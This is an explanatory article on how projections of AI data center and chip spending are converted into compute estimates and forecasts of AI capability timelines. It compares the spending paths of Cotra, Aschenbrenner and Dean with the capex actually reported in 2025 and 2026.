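# AI infrastructure spending projections as inputs to forecasts of AI capability and timelines

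## How a spending projection becomes a forecast of AI progress

An AI infrastructure spending projection estimates how much companies and governments will spend each year on the chips, buildings and power supply that AI needs. This money buys computing power, which is one of the main things that make AI systems better, so forecasters who assume a path of spending can estimate roughly when AI systems will be able to do a particular job.

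The underlying method predates the present boom. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted human-level AI for 2010, based on the number of operations per second that a human brain performs, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, reviews several forecasts of this kind in *AI Futures Model* (2025). It thinks the early ones hold up well compared with what most people were saying at the time, even though human-level AI did not arrive in 2010. Many present-day versions start with projected spending and estimate how much computing power it will buy.

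### The chain from dollars to a date

Spending means capital expenditure, or capex, which is the money that companies spend in a year on long-lived assets, here mainly chips, servers, data centers and their power supply. A forecast assumes a capex figure for each year, and this series of figures is its spending path. Actual spending below the path is a shortfall, and anything above it is an overshoot.

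Capex buys compute, or computing power. Compute is measured in two units, and confusing them leads to errors. The total work that goes into training a model is counted in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations. The speed of hardware is measured in H100-equivalents, or multiples of the speed of one Nvidia H100, so a chip three times as fast counts as three H100-equivalents. Price-performance is the amount of computing power that a dollar buys. It rises as chips improve and falls when they become more expensive, as in early 2026, when tight supply pushed up the hourly rental price of AI chips by about 30%.

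Each year's purchases add to the compute stock, meaning all the AI chips in operation. A company that buys a million H100-equivalents every year has one million after the first year, two million after the second and three million after the third, as long as the old chips keep running. Its stock grows even though its spending is flat, but by a smaller percentage each year. A slowdown, meaning a fall in the growth rate of spending or compute, is therefore much milder than a fall in compute.

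Purchases also have a lead time, the gap between deciding on an investment and having the resulting compute in use. *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from the research organization Epoch AI, estimates that a gigawatt-scale data center takes about two years to build. Installing the chips takes more time. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. About 16 million of those were running by then if chips take one quarter to go from sale to use, and about 12 million if they take two.

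By the same estimate, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the frontier labs inside Google and Meta together probably had less than half of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. Recommender systems, smaller developers and AI for images, biology or robotics likely use much of the rest. A forecaster therefore multiplies the world's stock of compute by a percentage share to estimate how much a leading developer has. The developer divides its compute between training the models it releases, testing ideas for better models, and answering customers' requests. Research and development takes most of AI companies' compute spending, according to the second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 100 experts helped prepare.

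Forecasters also account for better training methods, which reach the same performance with less compute. They multiply training compute by the gain from better algorithms since a base year, and call the result effective compute. For example, if a developer trains a model with 10²⁷ FLOP, using methods that need only a fifth of the compute that the base year's methods needed, the effective compute is 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

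Someone has to choose a test of "the same performance". *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) acknowledges that effective compute has no definition without an underlying measure of capability, and that treating training compute as a single number that determines capability looks increasingly fraught. Forecasters still use effective compute because the multiplication is convenient and there is no agreed replacement.

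The last step maps effective compute to a measure of capability, such as a benchmark score or a time horizon. A time horizon is the length of the tasks, measured by how long they take a skilled human, that a model completes half the time (or at another stated rate). The forecaster decides what level corresponds to the event of interest and finds the year in which projected effective compute is enough to reach it.

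### Growth rates and doubling times

Nearly every quantity in this chain grows exponentially, meaning it multiplies by the same factor in each period, so its doubling time is constant. A quantity that starts at 1 and doubles every year passes 1,000 in the tenth year. If a quantity grows by a factor of *g* each year, its doubling time in months is 12 × ln 2 / ln *g*, so fivefold growth per year means a doubling every 5.2 months.

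Epoch AI lists GPT-3, from May 2020, at 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP of training compute and Grok 4, from July 2025, at 5 × 10²⁶. That is an increase of about 1,600 times in a little over five years, or about 4.2 times per year, with a doubling every five to six months.

Forecasters often count in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, because factors multiply while orders of magnitude simply add.

| Quantity | Growth per year | Doubling time | Orders of magnitude per year | Source |
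|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute, frontier language models | 5× | 5.2 months | 0.70 | Epoch AI |
| Cost of training | 3.5× | 6.6 months | 0.54 | Epoch AI |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5× | 9 months | 0.40 | Epoch AI |
| Computing power per dollar | 1.49× | 1.7 years | 0.17 | Epoch AI |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 2× to 6× | 12 to 4.6 months | 0.30 to 0.78 | Bengio and colleagues |

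If training compute grows 5× a year and algorithmic efficiency grows 2×, effective compute grows 10× a year, or one order of magnitude. If algorithmic efficiency grows 6× instead, effective compute grows 30× a year, or about 1.5 orders of magnitude. A forecaster who believes that some capability needs a thousand times more effective compute than today would expect it in three years in the first case and about two in the second, with the same spending assumption in both.

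In the table, training runs also grow faster than the supply of chips, which is possible for a while if they use a larger share of the chips and run for longer.

It is worth checking how many years of growth a forecast compounds. Bengio and colleagues report that training compute would grow about 3,000-fold by 2030 if the recent trend continues, while forecasts consider 125-fold growth possible without hitting hard limits in energy, chips or data. At fivefold growth per year, compute grows 3,125-fold in five years and 125-fold in three, so a two-year difference changes the result by a factor of 25.

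### Why forecasters start from money

The reasons for forecasting compute are partly historical. Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* argues that the most impressive systems of the 2010s and early 2020s needed amounts of compute that would have been prohibitively expensive in 1980, and that simple methods began to work once computing became cheap enough. Data looked like the lesser constraint, since efficient training needs data to grow only about half as fast as compute. The essay also tentatively suggests that compute drives algorithmic progress, because finding better algorithms takes many experiments, but the evidence for this (similar rates of hardware and software progress in chess engines and other fields) is suggestive at best.

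Most of the growth in training compute has come from larger budgets. Epoch AI says this of the period since 2010, and the rates in the table are consistent with it. Training costs rise by a factor of 3.5 a year, and a dollar buys 1.49 times as much compute each year. Together these give growth of 5.2 times a year, close to the observed fivefold growth. The two rates cover different periods, so the match is rough, but it suggests that higher spending accounts for about three quarters of the growth, measured in orders of magnitude. Epoch AI has also broken the growth down into physical factors. Each year since 2018, training runs for leading models have used 1.69 times as many chips and lasted 1.53 times as long, both of which raise the cost, while each chip has become 1.41 times as fast.

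Spending is also visible early. Large technology companies give investors guidance on their capex for the year ahead, and a data center that opens in 2028 needs land, power contracts and construction crews well before that. Meta's Hyperion site should reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028, more than twice the largest AI data center known in November 2026. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's internal plans had its data center capacity growing from 1.9 gigawatts in 2025 to a low double-digit figure in 2027. Forecasters can see roughly what hardware will exist in a year or two, but they have no comparable information about algorithms and have to guess what researchers will have thought of by then.

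Companies may overbuild, adding more capacity than paying customers will use, and then cut back. Bengio and colleagues warn that if the investments do not produce revenue, companies may reduce them sharply, and the fivefold yearly growth in training compute would then slow.

The more serious objection is that spending may explain less of recent progress than it used to. In 2025 the AI Futures Project found that software accounted for most of the progress toward AGI in most runs of its model. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published the results of an 11-week study inside Anthropic. Scores on a composite of tests had been rising by about 15 points a year, but from October 2025 they rose by about 29 points a year, 1.9 times as fast (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR examined training compute, hiring, data and algorithms, and concluded that changes in the growth of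 training compute could not explain the speed-up, according to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report. The public version of the study omits the evidence for this conclusion, so outsiders cannot check it. METR guesses that by October 2026 AI itself supplied about 80% of the extra speed.

If AI systems speed up AI research enough, progress could accelerate without additional compute, a scenario called software-only acceleration. A forecast based only on spending would miss this. Spending would still matter, because automated researchers need compute for experiments and can run short of it, but progress would no longer be proportional to spending. A spending path is therefore best treated as one input whose weight may be falling, and a forecaster needs a separate assumption about how much AI contributes to its own development.

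### Which event the date refers to

A forecast date means little unless the forecast defines the event it predicts. That event is usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is hard to use in calculations because its definition is unsettled. Epoch AI asks whether AGI, if it means software that can do everything a human can do, has to surpass every human, the best tenth or the median one. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organization RAND, defines AGI as systems that perform most economically valuable work at or above human level, and describes seven other definitions in use.

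Transformative AI is defined by its effects rather than its abilities. It is AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Forecasters often turn this into a number, such as a tenfold acceleration of economic growth.

Others prefer narrower events. The Automated Coder is an AI for which a leading AI company would sooner lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. With a Superhuman AI Researcher, the company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human team in the world working without AI. The top-human-expert-dominating AI, or TED-AI, is a later milestone, at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. An advantage of these definitions is that a company could, in principle, tell when it had met them.

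The choice of definition changes the forecast date a great deal. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labor. Sarma and colleagues attribute the 69-year gap partly to deployment, since automating all labor takes economic adoption as well as ability, and partly to the wording of the question, which alone can shift answers by 10 to 15 years. A forecaster who applies the same spending path to both definitions will get two very different dates and may wrongly attribute the difference to chips.

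Defining a milestone narrowly does not remove the uncertainty, because the measure of progress toward it can still be imprecise. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) points out that in the AI Futures Project's model, changing a single parameter could move the forecast date for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. That parameter governs whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last. METR's own model does not use the time horizon and forecasts a different event, the automation of 99% of AI research and development.

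Published dates can be conditional too. Since August 2026, the AI Futures Project's figures have been conditional on development going as fast as is technically feasible, with no government or company choosing to slow it. Anyone who quotes them as unconditional predictions is also assuming that no one will make that choice.

### When, who, and how long to prepare

A spending projection can help with three different questions, and they need different parts of the chain.

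The relevant input for estimating when a capability will arrive is the effective compute of the best-equipped developer. World spending affects the estimate only through that developer's share of it, so total spending can fall short of projections while the leader's effective compute keeps growing.

Which company or country reaches a given AI capability first depends on how compute is divided among them. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, Anthropic probably over 1 million, and xAI 600,000 to 700,000. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that Anthropic's compute spending has been growing about 4x a year, compared with 3x for OpenAI, so the gap between them could close quickly. Companies also rent compute from each other. In 2026 xAI agreed to rent its whole Colossus 1 data center, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, to Anthropic, so a projection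 that assigned those chips to xAI because it paid for them would have credited the wrong company.

The time available to prepare depends on what one is preparing for. Sarma and colleagues distinguish when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, from when it is widely deployed and when it measurably affects society. Electrification took two to four decades to raise productivity across American manufacturing, whereas ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. Labor and education policy can wait for economic signs, but safety and security measures cannot, because a dangerous capability may matter before anyone outside the company has access to it.

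The time for that first stage can shrink fast. In August 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, then the most bullish member of the AI Futures Project, gave a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. By November, after METR's findings, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all expected one in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026). A data center takes about two years to build, so if the November forecast is right, the relevant hardware is already running or under construction, and most of the money companies commit from now on will affect what comes afterwards.

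## Choosing a spending path and checking it against what was spent

Forecasting AI progress from spending requires a spending path, and most forecasters borrow one. Three are especially well known. Ajeya Cotra, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, built one into the 2020 biological anchors report, which estimates when training transformative AI will become affordable. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave another in the chapter *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster* of his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) supplied the numbers behind AI 2027, a scenario in which AI systems far surpass human researchers by the end of 2027.

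These three sources contain five series, and no two of them measure the same thing.

| Forecast | What the number measures | Path |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020 | Computing cost of the most expensive single training run, in 2020 dollars | $1B in 2025, doubling about every two years, $100B by 2040, ceiling of 1% of the largest economy's GDP |
| Aschenbrenner, 2024: largest cluster | Cost of building the largest training cluster | Billions in 2024, tens of billions in 2026, hundreds of billions in 2028, over $1T in 2030 (100 gigawatts) |
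| Aschenbrenner, 2024: world | All AI investment in a year | $150B in 2024, $500B in 2026, $2T in 2028, $8T in 2030 |
| Dean, 2025: world | All AI data center spending in a year | $270B in 2024, $400B in 2025, $600B in 2026, $1T in 2027 |
| Dean, 2025: leading company | One company's compute bill for a year | $6B in 2024, $16B in 2025, $40B in 2026, $100B in 2027 |

### Cotra's single training run

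Cotra asked how much a company could raise for one project that might transform the economy, and Rose Hadshar quotes the reasoning in a comparison written with the Forecasting Research Institute. Microsoft and Alphabet each held more than $100 billion in cash at the end of 2019, and a company might borrow 10% to 50% of its market value, adding $100 billion to $500 billion. Cotra concluded that an AI company could spend hundreds of billions of dollars on such a project by about 2040. With salaries, data and smaller experiments included, the whole project would cost 2 to 10 times as much as the final training run, so Cotra estimated about $100 billion for the run itself.

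Growing from $1 billion in 2025 to $100 billion in 2040 takes 6.6 doublings, or one every 27 months. Cotra rounded this to two years, though doubling exactly every two years would reach $181 billion. The ceiling of 1% of GDP is based on older megaprojects. The Manhattan Project cost about 1.7% of one year's GDP, spread over five years, and the Apollo program about 3.6%, spread over its four peak years. Once spending reaches the ceiling, it grows only as fast as the economy, at about 3% a year.

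Cotra's starting point has held up well. Dean cites an estimate of about $100 million for training GPT-4 in mid-2022. If costs then grew 3.5-fold each year, the trend Epoch AI measures, the largest run would have cost a little over $2 billion at the start of 2025, within a factor of about two of Cotra's guess. Cotra's growth rate after 2025 looks much too slow. On Epoch AI's trend, the cost of the largest run would grow from $1 billion to $100 billion in under four years, reaching that level around 2028 or 2029. I don't think anyone can be sure the trend will last that long, but a forecaster who uses Cotra's path today is assuming that it will end almost immediately.

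Other forecasters did worse by being more cautious. Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people, 80 of them superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments), how much the largest AI experiment would cost by the end of 2024. One team's median answer was $25 million. Some forecasters argued that costs had stayed near $10 million for several years and that technology companies were cutting spending. By then OpenAI had finished training GPT-4, at a cost of about four times the team's figure, but had not announced it.

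### Aschenbrenner's two series

Aschenbrenner's projections for world AI investment and for the largest cluster are easy to mix up because both reach a trillion dollars. World AI investment passes $1 trillion a year by 2027. The trillion-dollar cluster, a single installation of about 100 million H100-equivalents, comes around 2030, when the world would invest $8 trillion, so the cluster would cost about an eighth of that year's investment. It is therefore a mistake, though a common one, to compare the 2026 capital expenditure of all cloud companies with the trillion-dollar cluster.

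The two series also grow at different speeds. Aschenbrenner projected that the largest cluster's computing power would grow about 3.2-fold a year and world investment about twofold. For 2024 he started from Nvidia's data center revenue, which was nearing $100 billion a year, and added other chip makers' revenue and the cost of buildings, cooling and power. He then doubled the total for each following year.

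A cluster's cost is the price of building it, and companies use it for years. Aschenbrenner put GPT-4's cluster at about $500 million, compared with the $100 million people usually quote for renting the chips during the training run. His cluster series is therefore several times higher than a series of training-run costs like Cotra's for the same model. He considered it "pretty likely" that a cluster costing about $100 billion or less would be enough for AGI, and did not think the trillion-dollar cluster was necessary.

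### The path behind AI 2027

Dean forecast spending from the supply of chips. Advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory, two parts of chip manufacturing that were in short supply, would let production grow by a factor of 1.65 a year. Each chip would also become about 1.35 times as efficient each year, so the computing power sold would grow by a factor of about 2.2 a year. Dean then estimated what it would cost to own all the hardware the industry could buy.

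The spending series for the leading company starts from OpenAI's 2024 compute bill of $5 billion to $6 billion and multiplies it by about 2.5 each year from 2025 on. Dean expects the company's revenue to grow even faster, from $4 billion in 2024 to $140 billion in 2027. That revenue growth depends on AI systems becoming good enough to sell as substitutes for remote workers.

### What companies spent in 2025 and 2026

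Company reports for July to September 2026 are the most direct evidence of what was spent. In *Follow the CAPEX*, Fitzgerald (2026) puts the combined capex of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft at $210 billion for the quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. The companies' guidance for all of 2026 changed as follows.

| Company | January 2026 | July 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200B | $220B | $220B |
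| Google | $175–185B | $195–205B | $195–205B |
| Meta | $115–135B | $130–145B | $135–145B |
| Microsoft | over $140B (estimate) | $175B | $170B |
| Total | over $640B | $720–745B | $720–740B |

Microsoft's cut does not seem to reflect weaker demand. Its finance chief, Amy Hood, attributed the lower spending to late deliveries of capacity from other firms and said demand still exceeded supply (Chittum 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*).

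None of the four has given a figure for 2027. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" and Google expects a significant increase. Google has signed $924 billion of future purchase commitments, plus $152 billion of leases and other obligations that have not yet started. These run over several years, so they do not fix the 2027 total, but they make a sharp fall that year unlikely. Fitzgerald thinks the four companies will probably spend $1 trillion together. In September 2026, Goldman Sachs expected the five largest American firms to spend $1.2 trillion.

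Analysts who count more companies get larger totals. The market research firm TrendForce follows nine cloud companies: Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle, ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu. In October it forecast that they would spend $957 billion in 2026, up 106%, and more than $1.5 trillion in 2027, according to EconoTimes (2026), *Cloud Providers’ 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion*. Vanguard's chart of analysts' consensus, *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*, covers only the largest cloud companies. The research firm Dell'Oro counts all companies' data center capex, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Dell’Oro* (2026), while IDC (2026) counts only servers and storage for AI.

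| Whose spending, and on what | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four US companies, all capex | – | $720–740B | about $1T | Fitzgerald |
| Largest cloud companies, all capex | $416B | $777B | $1.1T | Vanguard |
| Nine US and Chinese cloud companies, all capex | $465B | $957B | over $1.5T | EconoTimes |
| All companies, data centers | – | over $1T | – | IEEE ComSoc |
| All buyers, AI servers and storage | $318B | $497B | – | IDC |

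For 2026 the largest total is about twice the smallest, although every row is a reasonable estimate of industry spending. If the four American companies spend about $730 billion, Oracle and the four Chinese companies must account for the other $227 billion in TrendForce's total. That seems like a lot, and TrendForce may be counting the American companies' spending more broadly than the companies do.

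### How far the forecasts for 2026 moved

TrendForce revised its own forecast for 2026 several times, starting with *CSP CapEx to Soar Past US$520 Billion in 2026* (2025). ("CSP" stands for cloud service provider.)

| Forecast made in | Companies | Capex in 2026 | Growth over 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 8 | $520B | about 24% |
| November 2025 | 8 | over $600B | 40% |
| February 2026 | 8 | over $710B | about 61% |
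| May 2026 | 9 | about $830B | 79% |
| October 2026 | 9 | $957B | 106% |

In May TrendForce added ByteDance to the list, so the forecasts are not quite comparable. The growth rates in the February and May forecasts imply 2025 totals of about $441 billion and $464 billion, so ByteDance added only about $23 billion to the base year, and most of the increase does not come from including it. A forecaster who used the October 2025 figure as the central path would have been too low by nearly half only one year ahead.

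The companies' own guidance was much more accurate. In January it totaled at least $640 billion for the four American firms, and by October it had risen about 14%. TrendForce's forecast of the nine companies' spending in 2027 rose from about $1.3 trillion in August to more than $1.5 trillion in October.

Higher prices explain part of these increases. In May TrendForce attributed about $25 billion of Microsoft's planned spending to rising component costs. In October it forecast that AI server revenue would rise from $479 billion in 2026 to nearly $920 billion in 2027 while shipments grew only about 36%, which implies about 41% more revenue per server. Some of that increase is because the newer systems are more powerful, but TrendForce also links it to shortages, especially of memory, and to advance payments that suppliers ask for. Spending can therefore exceed a path in dollars without buying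 more compute than the path assumed.

### Comparing like with like

Aschenbrenner's $500 billion and Dean's $600 billion for 2026 cover spending on AI, including the buildings and power supply. The nine companies' capex is a poor match because it includes things like Amazon's warehouses and leaves out what smaller AI companies spend on their own data centers. Only $51.1 billion of Amazon's $78.7 billion in the third quarter went to its cloud division.

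IDC's $497 billion for 2026 counts only AI hardware. Google reports that about 65% of its spending on technical infrastructure goes to servers and networking equipment and 35% to data centers. If AI spending elsewhere splits the same way, IDC's figure implies about $765 billion in total. This rough estimate, based on one company's accounts, is about 50% above Aschenbrenner's path for 2026 and about 25% above Dean's. The same calculation for 2025 gives $489 billion, against Dean's $400 billion. Aschenbrenner's forecast almost exactly matches IDC's unadjusted number, but TrendForce's figure for actual spending is nearly double the forecast.

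Dean's series for the leading company is easier to check. Epoch AI cites testimony in which Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, put its compute bill for 2026 at $50 billion, three times as much as in 2025. That implies it spent about $17 billion in 2025. Compared with these figures, Dean's April 2025 forecast of $16 billion for 2025 and $40 billion for 2026 is very good.

The largest cluster is growing more slowly than Aschenbrenner expected. His path multiplies its power by ten every two years, or doubles it every 7.2 months. In *Trends in AI supercomputers*, Epoch AI examined more than 500 systems from 2019 to 2025 and found that power requirements and hardware costs doubled every year. On that trend, the largest system in 2030 would need 9 gigawatts and cost hundreds of billions of dollars. Growth has since picked up slightly, with the record for a single data center doubling every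 ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Starting from the 1 gigawatt that Aschenbrenner expected in 2026, doubling every ten months gives about 28 gigawatts in 2030, compared with 100 on his path.

The gap is similar but smaller for individual sites. Meta's Hyperion, at the size planned for January 2028, would be about a quarter below Aschenbrenner's line, which passes 5 million H100-equivalents in that month. This gap may matter less than it seems, because a company can train one model across several sites. Aschenbrenner called the extent of such distributed training a key uncertainty.

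Aschenbrenner's pairing of $1 trillion with 100 gigawatts is also a problem, because it implies a cost of about $10 billion per gigawatt. If "hundreds of billions" in Epoch AI's projection means at least $200 billion for 9 gigawatts, a gigawatt costs more than $20 billion, and a 100-gigawatt cluster would cost over $2 trillion. Anyone using Aschenbrenner's path should decide whether to rely on its dollar figure or its power figure.

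### What the audits found

Aschenbrenner attached dates to his numbers, so other people could check them. Nathan Delisle's June 2025 audit compared the essay with public data one year on, interpolating between the dated figures to estimate where each quantity should have been. Investment should have reached about $300 billion a year. The four largest American firms were planning about $320 billion, so Delisle judged it on track, although some of that money was not for AI. The largest training clusters were 1.5 to 3 times smaller than projected, and revenue was several months behind.

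For the March 2026 evaluation, Jamie Harris had Anthropic's Claude check the essay's main claims against the available evidence, and Google's Gemini criticize the results. The clearest shortfall was again revenue. Aschenbrenner had suggested that a company like Google or Microsoft would reach $100 billion in annual AI revenue by about mid-2026, but the most generous figure Harris found was $60 billion. That is short by a factor of less than two, with a few months left.

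Edison (2026), in *Situational Awareness: A Two-Year Scorecard*, graded each of Aschenbrenner's predictions as on track, wrong, open or pending, and stated in advance what evidence would change the grade. Edison graded the investment prediction "on track (exceeded)" and considered it the most clearly vindicated. Edison did not give credit for the revenue prediction, because OpenAI's revenue was a little over $25 billion a year in the spring and Anthropic's was $19 billion to $20 billion. Edison left the prediction of AGI by 2027 open.

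The three audits are not fully independent. Edison relies on Delisle for the growth of effective compute and on Harris for revenue, and both Edison and Harris used Claude for much of their research. The audits therefore should not count as three separate confirmations, though this doesn't cast doubt on their verdict on investment, because the spending totals are easy to check.

A fourth audit, Philipp Dubach's *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (2026), reaches a similar view of the technology and infrastructure forecasts and finds that the political ones mostly failed. The AI companies did not merge under the US government, for instance, and the United States loosened its chip export controls instead of tightening them. Dubach adds that anyone who read specialist chip analysis and AMD's investor presentations could have worked out most of the successful predictions in 2024.

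The gap between investment and revenue deserves more attention than the audits give it. Aschenbrenner expected AI revenue to justify the investment, though he allowed for investment to run ahead as long as each round of chips kept producing returns. Revenue fell behind, and investment ran further ahead of it than he had projected. His path was right about the amount invested, but companies were relying more on expected future revenue than he had assumed. A forecaster who extends his path is relying on that revenue too.

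### What an accurate spending forecast says about capability

A correct spending forecast shows that its author understood how much companies would be willing and able to pay. It is weak evidence about when AI will reach a given capability, because every later step in getting from spending to a date can be wrong.

Suppose two forecasters both project $500 billion of spending in 2026. One thinks automating AI research takes 10 times today's effective compute, and the other thinks it takes 1,000 times. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, the first expects automation in one year and the second in three. Actual spending of $500 billion in 2026 would support both timelines equally.

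Dean's forecast has the same division. Dean describes the projections of chip production and of how chips are distributed among companies as relatively independent of the AI 2027 scenario, but says the later parts, on how a leading company uses its compute and on industry finances, depend far more on AI improving rapidly. The spending total belongs to the independent part, so its accuracy is weak evidence of whether AI systems will behave as they do in the scenario.

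Revenue is a better test because customers pay for what AI systems can do now, but adoption takes time, and slow sales can hide fast progress. Aschenbrenner made this point too, and thought systems short of AGI might sell slowly because companies would find them hard to fit into their work.

The spending record is still useful, because a large shortfall would have undermined all the dates that depended on it. But METR's finding about the speed-up inside Anthropic suggests that capability can also advance faster than a correct spending path implies. In June 2026, Edison considered Aschenbrenner's date for AGI still open, and the November forecast by Lifland and colleagues, which assumes no deliberate slowdown, also points to 2027. Aschenbrenner may turn out to be right about both money and dates, but people will have to judge the dates from what the systems do.

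### Rules for choosing a path

**A spending path should state whose spending it covers and what the money buys.** "AI capex of $1 trillion" could cover four companies or all of them, and all capital expenditure or only AI hardware. Estimates differ even for finished years. For 2025, S&P Global (2026) counts $228 billion of revenue from AI infrastructure for training and running models, while IDC counts $318 billion for AI servers and storage. A path should also use one definition throughout, since switching from IDC's figures to TrendForce's between 2026 and 2027 would make spending appear to triple.

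A spending projection should state which year's dollars it uses and whether its years are calendar or fiscal. Cotra used 2020 dollars, whereas company guidance is in current dollars. At 3% inflation, $1 in 2020 is worth about $1.34 in 2030, a difference that is small next to the others here but easy to correct. Microsoft's fiscal year starts in July, so the $45.2 billion in its latest first fiscal quarter was spent in the third calendar quarter of 2026.

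**One year's growth rate is, on its own, a poor guide to spending in 2030.** In Vanguard's series, capex fell from $159 billion in 2022 to $154 billion in 2023, then rose 56% in 2024, 73% in 2025 and 87% in 2026. A forecaster who extended the 2023 rate would have missed this increase. If the nine companies in TrendForce's forecast kept growing at this year's 106%, they would spend about $17 trillion in 2030, roughly half of today's US GDP. Lead times and signed contracts are good reasons to trust a figure for 2027, but much weaker reasons to trust one for 2030, which depends on whether financing, power and chip supply can keep up.

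**We recommend using a low, a central and a high spending path.** The table below gives all three for the nine cloud companies, in trillions of current dollars, starting from $957 billion in 2026.

| Path | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | Total, 2027–2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 5.7 |
| Central | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.3 | 2.5 | 8.3 |
| High | 1.5 | 2.2 | 3.1 | 4.3 | 11.1 |

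The low path takes the analysts' consensus from Vanguard, which is almost flat after 2027, and scales it up to cover nine companies. It doesn't include a crash, so someone who expects companies to overbuild should add a path in which spending falls.

The central path uses TrendForce's 60% growth for 2027 and halves the growth rate each year after that. This path is a judgment, but its average growth of about 27% a year from 2026 to 2030 is close to other forecasts on narrower measures. IDC's forecast of $1.08 trillion for 2029 implies about 30% a year from 2026, and S&P Global's figures for 2025 to 2030 imply about 31%.

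In the high path, spending grows 60% in 2027 and then 41% a year, the average rate in Vanguard's series from 2020 to 2026. That average includes the dip in 2023, so the path does not treat every year as a repeat of 2026. The path assumes that AI revenue will grow enough to pay for more than $4 trillion of spending a year by 2030, and a forecaster who uses it should say where that revenue would come from.

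Annual spending in 2030 is almost three times as high on the high path as on the low one, but total spending since 2026 is only about twice as high. The total matters more for the compute stock, because most of the chips companies buy in 2027 will probably still be running in 2030.

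## Converting dollars into computing power at the leading developers

Spending paths are in dollars, and forecasts of AI progress need compute. One formula connects the two:

> next year's stock = surviving stock + spending × compute per dollar

The compute stock is measured in H100-equivalents, and the surviving stock is what remains of this year's stock after owners retire their old chips. Spending includes only next year's money for AI hardware. Compute per dollar is the number of H100-equivalents that a dollar buys. Spending and compute per dollar have to include the same items, so a forecaster who counts buildings in spending must also include them in the price.

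Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* calculates H100-equivalents by dividing a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's, so one of Google's TPUv7 chips counts as about 2.3. Real performance also depends on memory, networking and software, and can differ greatly from this specification. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the capacity of the world's chips to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while their 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold.

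### From capital expenditure to chips

The first step is to remove non-AI spending. Cloud companies are still buying ordinary servers, partly because AI agents create work for those too, according to Dell'Oro research reported by IEEE ComSoc. IDC's *Servers Market Insights* projects that companies will spend $685 billion on servers of all kinds in 2026, and TrendForce expects about $479 billion in AI server revenue. That suggests an AI share of about 70%, though the two firms may count differently. EconoTimes reports that TrendForce expects the share to reach 81% in 2027.

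Some AI spending buys no compute in the year it happens. Part of it pays for leases and power contracts that companies will use later, or for the upkeep of existing systems, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026).

The next step is to separate spending on chips and servers from spending on buildings and power. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the up-front cost of a typical one-gigawatt AI data center at $38 billion. To compare this with running costs, Epoch AI converts it to a yearly cost, multiplying the price of servers and networking by 0.24 and the price of the facility by 0.13, with the lower rate for the facility because buildings last longer. The yearly total is $8.5 billion, including $0.9 billion of operating expenses. These figures imply that about $24 billion of the $38 billion goes to servers and networking and about $14 billion to everything else, a 64/36 split close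 to the 65/35 that Google reports for its technical infrastructure. The bank Bernstein, quoted in *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*, also finds that mechanical and electrical systems take close to a third of the cost.

One gigawatt can power about 480,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips, which have the computing power of about 1.2 million H100s, if each GB200 needs 2,090 watts including its share of the server and network.

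| What the money covers | Cost per H100-equivalent, GB200 at 2025 prices |
|---|---|
| Chips only | about $15,000 |
| Chips, servers and networking | about $20,000 |
| The whole data center | about $31,000 |

Suppose a cloud company reports $100 billion of capex. If 70% is for AI and 65% of that goes to servers and networking, the remaining $45.5 billion buys about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Dividing the whole $100 billion by the price of the chips alone gives 6.8 million, which is too high by a factor of about three.

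This method gives only a rough estimate. IDC counted $318 billion of spending on AI servers and storage in 2025, enough to buy 16 million H100-equivalents at $20,000 each. Epoch AI estimates that the total ever sold tripled to about 20 million during the year, so buyers added about 13 million. The method's figure is about 20% too high, probably because IDC includes storage and because many of the chips sold early in the year were older models that gave less compute per dollar.

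### How much compute a dollar buys

Two estimates of the improvement in price-performance are in common use. Epoch AI divided the total performance of all the AI chips sold in each quarter from 2023 to 2025 by what buyers paid, and found that performance per dollar rose 49% a year after inflation, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%, or 45% a year in current dollars. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) finds a slower trend over a longer period, with performance per dollar doubling about every 2.5 years since the early 2010s, or 32% a year.

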